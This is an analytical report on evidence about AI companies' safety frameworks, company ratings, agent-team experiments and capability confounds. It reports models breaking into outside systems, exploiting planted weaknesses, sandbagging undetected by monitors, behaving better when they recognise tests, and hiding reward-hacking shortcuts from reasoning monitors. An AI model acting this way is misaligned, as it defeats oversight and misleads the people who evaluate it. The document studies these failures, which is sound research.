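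Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider checking whether Anthropic followed its policy would have no fixed test result to look for.

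Companies test a model before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic also promises a broader risk report every three to six months. The company commits to a full outside review only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge the risk. It calls outside review an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

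Internal escalation means passing a warning to people who can stop the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system the company introduced after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Simple detectors check everything a model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when on-call staff let a suspicious test continue. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

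### Weaker pledges and stricter controls

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, though it concedes that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, but warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

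Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

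Day-to-day controls have become stricter over the same months. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitors all of it for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a new model must pass an alignment test, a check that it behaves as intended, before staff can use it.

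Frequent changes make these processes hard to evaluate. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and each of the first four was in force for 27 to 43 days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework as its models approached the thresholds. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, which OpenAI denies.

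### What the company ratings measure

For the newest AI Safety Index, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Area | Indicators | What the experts looked at | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | C+ |
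| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, known incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Content of published frameworks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, research | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary pledges, policy positions | B+ |

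In the Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, only the "current harms" area mainly measures results, and it counts for a sixth of the overall grade. Companies' actual safety incidents are one of its nine indicators. A company gets credit under "information sharing" for answering the institute's questionnaire. The risk assessment grades cover tests that companies have run, not just promised, but the evidence comes largely from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume they are true.

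The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. Their comments may be more useful than the grades. They urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use, because its outside testers did not finish until after that use had begun. A few weeks later, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test. But the recommendation was one of four to OpenAI, and it concerned internal use in general, not the isolation of test environments.

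SaferAI, a non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores cover what the companies committed to, not whether they kept those commitments. A company that combined the best practices found among its peers would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median.

These scores can change quickly. Semafor reported that in an earlier round Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. A company can rewrite a document much faster than it can change how its staff work, so Meta's rise may not reflect an equal improvement in its safety practice. Assessors of software maturity, by contrast, visited the firms they rated.

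Nobody has shown that better-rated companies cause less harm, and there are too few companies for a convincing test. Even if researchers had comparable incident counts for seven companies, the correlation between rating and incidents would have to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant. Ratings would then have to explain about 57 per cent of the variance in incidents, so the test could detect only a very strong link. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.47, which Joslin and Müller found for project methods, would take about 33 companies, far more than the number developing the most advanced models.

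Incident counts would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-rated companies, both disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems. They also have some of the most capable models, and they look for such incidents and publish them. A company that reports no incidents may be safer, may have models less able to cause one, or may not be checking.

### When a framework delayed a model

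OpenAI's framework visibly delayed a model for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; in this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that a large training run had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

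This is good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does. It is less clear how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities, and it might have tightened security after the break-in even without a framework. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how late it was.

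It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed the framework in full. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to resume them.

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in several respects. In attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting security weaknesses nearby. Sol tried to exploit them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, finding no attempts would still be compatible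 with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

These comparisons are between two models rather than two processes. OpenAI attributes the gain to improvements throughout Astra's development, from the choice of training data onwards, so much of it probably predates the August pause. Showing what the pause achieved would require test results for Astra from before and after it.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed it to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Threshold tests work only if a model shows what it can do, so the process that triggered the delay has a weakness. *How rising AI capability distorts comparisons* covers the general problem.

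By contrast, Anthropic concluded, also in August, that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two decisions could both be right, since the models and safeguards differ, but there is no agreed test for whether either company was wrong. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of a release that the company's own process had allowed.

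Documented breaches of a framework are harder to find, partly because a company can change a rule before it applies. Some frameworks are also too loose to breach. The experts who graded xAI, for example, found no procedure connecting its thresholds to its release decisions. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and its board receives a quarterly summary, but the company says only that it "may" tell the public about serious violations.

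### An experiment with teams of AI agents

The best evidence that a safety process changes results comes from an experiment on AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a file system or a web browser to carry out tasks. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, had found on 12 tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than a single agent but behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happened and which ways of organising a team would help.

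In one of the two software tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, and they deliberately chose goals that no program could meet together. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

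In the other software task, agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. The list was supposed to attract at least five million views and contain no more than 5 per cent misinformation. Only 45 of the articles were genuine, so any list of 50 had at least 10 per cent misinformation, and no list could reach five million views.

The basic team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another. The researchers randomly assigned runs to this team, a single agent, or a team with an added safety process, and repeated each combination about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

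The basic teams were less safe than single agents, but the size of the gap varied widely by model and task. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower in a team than alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

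The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over the five models. In one task, the safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught. In the other, it is the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in points | News: gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
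| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having both worked best. On the news task, no team did as well as a single agent, and the gain from a safety lead alone could be due to chance. The gain from the group chat on the sepsis task could also be due to chance.

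Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The researchers had a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager check each programmer's work, then repeated all three setups with reviewers who were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, and making every programmer responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either. In studies of human software teams, reviews are among the better-supported practices, but those reviews mostly looked for coding mistakes, whereas the agents had to notice that a program with no obvious bugs was sending sick patients home.

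#### Why the safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm, or tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours cut the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The benefit of the safety document hardly changed, so the document probably worked by making the agents more cautious.

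This explanation is less well supported than the main result. The researchers acknowledge that they assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could cause hindsight bias, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance.

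The choice of arrangement explained about 16 per cent of the variance in safety scores on the sepsis task and 6 per cent on the news task, where the choice of model explained 24 per cent. These shares are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that an arrangement helps every model equally. The safety lead raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 79 points but left Opus 4.1's unchanged. Still, the results suggest that a safety process can clearly help without determining the outcome.

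#### How far the results reach

Because the two goals conflicted, a safer program nearly always cost more. A program that treated every patient, for example, would get a perfect safety score. The experiment therefore shows that some processes made teams more cautious, but not that they helped teams build a better program. A hospital may want that caution, but it is a different benefit from fewer defects.

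The researchers also tested agents that wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Another Claude model graded the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, appointing an independent ethics lead raised a team's score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. For most of the other models, the gap between team and single-agent scores was smaller to begin with. A second, smaller Claude model gave largely similar grades, but two models from one company may miss the same problems.

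Missing scores make the consulting task's results harder to interpret. In one group of 150 single-agent runs, 124 had no score, many because the agent produced no proposal. If agents produced nothing because they refused an unethical job, leaving those runs out would make single agents look less ethical than they were.

The main analysis of the two software tasks used more than 2,000 runs, so chance is a small problem within each task. But the two tasks gave different results for the safety lead, and two tasks are too few to show which result is typical. All the models came from Anthropic, which funded the work through a fellowship programme and employs two of the four researchers.

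### How this compares with the evidence on software projects

Experiments are easier to repeat with AI agents than with human teams. Based on the Norwegian study of four companies building the same system, a trial of whole projects would need about 90 companies in each group. Srinivasan and colleagues could repeat a small project 30 times for each arrangement because their developers were AI agents. For the same reason, OpenAI could rerun its hacking tasks with and without ChatGPT's safeguards. Experimental evidence on rules for how agents work could soon be better than anything available on human software teams.

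The processes that people carry out inside a company are harder to test, because each developer has one framework and one escalation system and changes them for all its models at once. Companies rarely use controlled experiments even to test models for dangerous abilities. None of the nine companies in the index had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship model that the experts assessed.

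| Kind of evidence | Software projects | AI safety processes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Many surveys with inconsistent definitions | No agreed count of incidents for a given amount of use |
| Questionnaires | Hundreds of managers describe both method and result | Five of nine companies answered questions about their practices |
| Company records | Defects before and after a change, over as much as 20 years | A few comparisons between successive models |
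| Trials | Short exercises, mostly on one practice | Simulated teams of agents, on a few tasks |

Studies of software teams and surgeons found that people often skip procedures they have formally adopted, and AI companies publish little about whether they follow their own. Anthropic's policy commits it to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. If Anthropic published the findings, they would help show whether its practice matches its written procedures, but the policy says the review will not cover "substantive outcomes".

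Even if companies published every outcome, the data would not easily show whether the frameworks work. Software projects fail often enough for researchers to compare failure rates, but the frameworks mainly aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. If a framework cut a company's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, detecting the reduction from catastrophes alone would take about 4,700 company-years with the framework and as many without it. Nine companies would need roughly a thousand years to produce those records.

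## How rising AI capability distorts comparisons

Even if every AI developer published a full count of its incidents, comparing the counts from before and after a change in procedure could mislead. A company that adopts a stricter testing rule in January will usually be running a much more capable model by December. Capability is a confounder because it affects both the procedures a company uses and the incidents it has. Calendar time causes a similar problem in software companies' records, but those records cover years of gradual change, while AI models change within months.

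### How fast capability is rising

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure of AI capability, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

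METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

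The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that newer rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the older rate.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

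Equal growth in the length of tasks AI can complete also doesn't mean equal growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

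AI may be progressing more slowly on ordinary work than on METR's tidy, self-contained tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A tenfold rise on METR's tasks may therefore mean a smaller rise in what a model can do, or break, in daily use.

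### New abilities bring new hazards

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if people misuse them. A weak coding assistant may delete the wrong file because it misreads an instruction. A stronger one rarely makes that mistake but may be able to find an unknown flaw in a server and exploit it, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. A company whose older models were too weak to break into anything would have had no such incidents, whatever procedures it followed.

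The size of this effect is unknown, but an invented example shows how much it could matter. A company has 100 incidents in one year and then adopts a new safety process. Over the next year, its models' task length doubles every 3.6 months, so it ends the year 10.08 times as long. People use the models for the same number of hours as in the first year. The table gives the number of incidents in the second year.

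| How risk per hour changes as task length grows | Process has no effect | Process halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of task length | 317 | 159 |
| Stays the same | 100 | 50 |
| Falls with the square root of task length | 31 | 16 |

If risk rises with the square root of task length, incidents increase by 59 per cent even after a company adopts a process that halves the risk at any given length, and managers might well scrap it. If risk falls at that rate, a useless process seems to cut incidents by more than two-thirds. Because the distortion can go either way, a reader cannot correct for it by assuming that companies' figures always look too good.

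Both patterns can occur in one company. Suppose 95 of the 100 incidents were careless mistakes and 5 were break-ins, and that mistakes fall in inverse proportion to the square root of task length while break-ins rise in proportion to it. Without any help from process, a tenfold increase in task length would cut mistakes to 30 and raise break-ins to 16. Total incidents would drop from 100 to 46 even though break-ins, the most serious kind, had roughly tripled.

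### Stricter rules for more dangerous models

Doctors usually give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on a strong drug may die more often than patients on a mild one, even if the strong drug saves lives. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the result.

AI safety frameworks create the same pattern deliberately, because they require extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. If Astra, under OpenAI's tighter controls, had more incidents than a weaker model under lighter ones, a simple comparison would make it look as if the controls had caused the difference.

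In another invented example, 50 AI systems have a light process and 50 have a strict one. The strict process halves incidents per million sessions for both less and more capable systems.

| | Light process | Strict process |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable systems | 45 systems with 2 incidents each | 5 systems with 1 incident each |
| More capable systems | 5 systems with 20 incidents each | 45 systems with 10 incidents each |
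| Average incidents per system | 3.8 | 9.1 |

Systems under the strict process have 2.4 times as many incidents on average as other systems, because most of them are capable and hazardous. Comparing systems of similar capability corrects for this difference.

Researchers studying AI have one advantage over those studying drugs, because a framework states in writing what triggers stricter treatment. But people can disagree about whether a model has met the condition, so anyone who sorts models by threshold has to decide whose judgement to use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a November comment in which METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic had probably already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR had just estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and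 October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability also affects the measurements. A safety test is meant to measure how a model behaves in real use, but a capable model may detect the test and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness, or test awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

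The ability seems to increase with model size, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. For each model, it distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

Such a classifier may be reacting to style instead of detecting awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, compares school maths problems with real user conversations, which differ in much more than their purpose. As its title indicates, larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Removing obvious signs of a test, such as multiple-choice layouts, may therefore hide the test from small models but not from large ones.

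Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, often recognised tests of its alignment and correctly identified their purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Counting how often models say they are in a test can understate how often they recognise one. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time, which *EvalDetectBench* treats as a lower bound on what they recognise.

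*EvalDetectBench* also measures only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently as a result. If they do, the effect on comparisons could be large. Suppose two successive models each misbehave in 10 per cent of real sessions, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. The older model recognises 20 per cent of tests and the newer one 60 per cent. Measured misbehaviour will fall from 8 to 4 per cent, and the improvement would be credited to a process introduced between the two models. OpenAI's finding that Astra never exploited the weaknesses that had tempted Sol could equally reflect test recognition or better behaviour.

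A model that recognises a capability test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could then stay below a threshold and keep the lighter safeguards meant for weaker models. Its later incidents would count as evidence against the lighter process, even though the fault was in the test that assigned the model to it.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Some safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) partly measure how capable a model is. To test this, Ren and colleagues in 2024 combined scores on tests such as school maths and general knowledge into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed the capability score, with every scale set so that a higher score meant safer behaviour.

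| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |

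Scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated with general ability about as strongly as scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate with each other (81.5 per cent). On sycophancy, more capable models did worse.

Small differences in a measure can change the answer. Ren and colleagues examined two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent. The other score measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1 per cent. A company using the Brier score could therefore report "better calibration" after training a larger model, even if calibration had not improved.

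Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A gain on a safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But the gain is poor evidence that a safety process worked, since a larger model trained without the process would probably have scored higher too.

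Later work suggests that the link between capability and safety is weaker and less consistent on tests of newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment among 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. Squaring these figures shows that capability accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings in the smaller set and under 3 per cent in the larger one.

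*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights situations, also found that capability gains brought little improvement in safety. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the safety score by 0.09. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced weaknesses by much more than expected from general progress.

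Researchers have to check whether the safety score on each benchmark rises with capability. They also have to repeat the check as new models appear, because the audit's result changed when 19 models were added.

### More use, more incidents

People also use AI systems more as the systems improve. By February 2026, about a year after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was writing about 4 per cent of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site (METR, 2026). Incidents involving such a tool would have risen from zero over that year under any safety process.

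In the invented example where risk rises with the square root of task length, suppose hours of use also triple during the year. Even with the process that halves risk, there would then be 476 incidents instead of 159. To keep the count at 100, the process would have to cut risk by almost 90 per cent.

Dividing incidents by exposure removes this distortion only if each unit of exposure keeps representing the same amount of work. Suppose a typical session used to cover an hour's worth of human work and now covers ten. If the risk for each hour's worth of work halves, incidents per session still rise fivefold. Incidents per hour of the user's time would also be misleading, because some developers now run several agents at once and do other work while they wait.

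People also choose different work, and some developers told METR that they now attempt tasks that suit the strengths of AI agents. If people begin to trust agents with customer databases and payment systems, the average session becomes riskier even when the model and the process stay the same.

### Results that expire

METR's trials of AI coding tools show how quickly good evidence can go out of date. In the first, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster.

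This was a real experiment, and its result contradicted what the participants thought, so it deserved the attention it got. But it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, of whom 10 had been in the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | Over 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
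| Change in time per task with AI | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | Returning developers: 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer); new developers: 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

The figures in brackets are confidence intervals. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group's gain is statistically significant. METR thinks the real gain in early 2026 was probably larger than in early 2025 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

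The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that did not allow AI. The lower pay probably also made people more selective.

Suppose 100 tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces total time by 20 per cent. If developers leave 20 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, it will show a saving of 12.5 per cent on the remaining 80.

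METR listed several ways to redesign the trial. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would discourage more of them from joining and make a real effect harder to detect. Better questionnaires and records of work with AI agents could supplement the experiments, though neither involves random assignment.

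Trials of AI safety processes could have a similar problem. Teams that expect a slow review might keep urgent work out of the trial, so researchers would test the review on the changes where delay matters least. And once staff rely on a safeguard, few companies will agree to switch it off for half their work.

When the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a trial that takes a year from first measurement to publication describes models that can handle tasks only a tenth as long as the newest ones can. Annual reports have the same problem. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* discusses an update published between editions of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. Models that reason step by step were new when the 2025 edition appeared and in daily use by the time of the update.

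Forecasts and measuring instruments can also go out of date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. That estimate was very rough (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had too few long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and guessed the times for the rest. Cotra called the task set nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

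In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the change of tasks makes it hard to know whether the forecast was right. It also makes it hard to use task length to adjust incident counts over that year.

### What adjustment can do

The simplest remedy is to compare two processes on the same model at the same time, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with teams of agents and OpenAI did with its hacking tasks. Capability and hazards are then the same for both processes.

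Test awareness does less damage to such comparisons. Suppose a process halves real misbehaviour from 10 to 5 per cent, and the model behaves perfectly in the 60 per cent of tests that it recognises. The measured rates will be 4 and 2 per cent. The process still halves the rate, but detecting the smaller gap reliably takes about 1,140 tests per group instead of 430. The comparison becomes unfair only if the process makes a test easier to recognise, for example through a visible monitor that appears mainly in tests.

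A result from one model may not apply to the next. For example, a company that tested a safety lead only on Opus 4.1 would have dropped the idea, even though it greatly helped the newer Mythos Preview on the sepsis task.

When researchers have to compare different models, they can estimate how incidents or safety scores change with capability and adjust for that difference statistically. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for models from seven organisations. After the adjustment, the organisation that made a model still accounted for roughly 34 per cent of the variation in rankings on one safety measure and 57 per cent on another.

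This gives some support to the view that a developer's choices matter, because models of similar ability differed in safety depending on who made them. But organisations differ in their training data, their products and how readily their models refuse requests, as well as in process discipline. The jailbreak measure, which tests whether people can get round a model's safeguards, also could not rank half of the 22 models tested against each other, because those models refused every harmful request.

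Controlling for rising capability also requires the right formula for how risk grows with task length. In the invented example, the process halved the risk, but incidents still rose by 59 per cent. An analyst who knows that risk grows with the square root of task length can recover the true effect. One who assumes the fourth root will estimate that the process cut risk by 11 per cent, and one who assumes direct proportion will estimate 84 per cent. Nobody has measured the true relationship. Errors in the doubling time matter much less, since a 10 per cent error would put the estimated benefit between about 45 and 56 per cent.

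The relationship may not follow a simple formula, because Fithian found that some tenfold jumps are much easier than others. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, researchers can still compare models of similar rank but cannot safely adjust for a wide gap between models.

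Comparisons fail most seriously when stricter process goes with higher capability. The table of 100 systems allowed a fair comparison because a few capable systems had the light process and a few weak ones had the strict process, ten in all. If companies applied their thresholds perfectly, no such systems would exist. Two of the table's four cells would be empty, and filling them would require assuming how risk depends on capability.

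Real companies are close to that position, because each new model tends to be more capable and subject to newer rules. If the correlation between capability and the strictness of the rules were 0.99, researchers would need about fifty times as much data to estimate the effect of strictness as precisely as they could if the two were unrelated. *What good evidence on AI safety processes would require* covers study designs that separate the two effects.

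Adjusting for capability can also hide a real benefit. If a safety process works by removing a dangerous skill from a model, the model's measured capability may fall. An analyst who compares it only with other models that lack the skill will find no advantage, because the adjustment has removed the process's effect.

Outside researchers often lack the data to adjust for capability. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal figures on training and unreleased models. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers cannot use the redacted figures to check whether a change in Anthropic's incidents came from its procedures or its models.

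## What good evidence on AI safety processes would require

To find out whether a safety procedure works, an AI developer has to define harm before seeing any results and have people who do not run the procedure count the harms. It then has to compare the same model with and without the procedure, over enough use to detect a difference. Regulators and researchers in other fields have already done much of this, sometimes cheaply.

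### Choosing what to count

A procedure can improve the number a company tracks while making the underlying problem worse. Google found an example in its own training. Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high training score without doing the task properly, and developers try to discourage this. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in a forum thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

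| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

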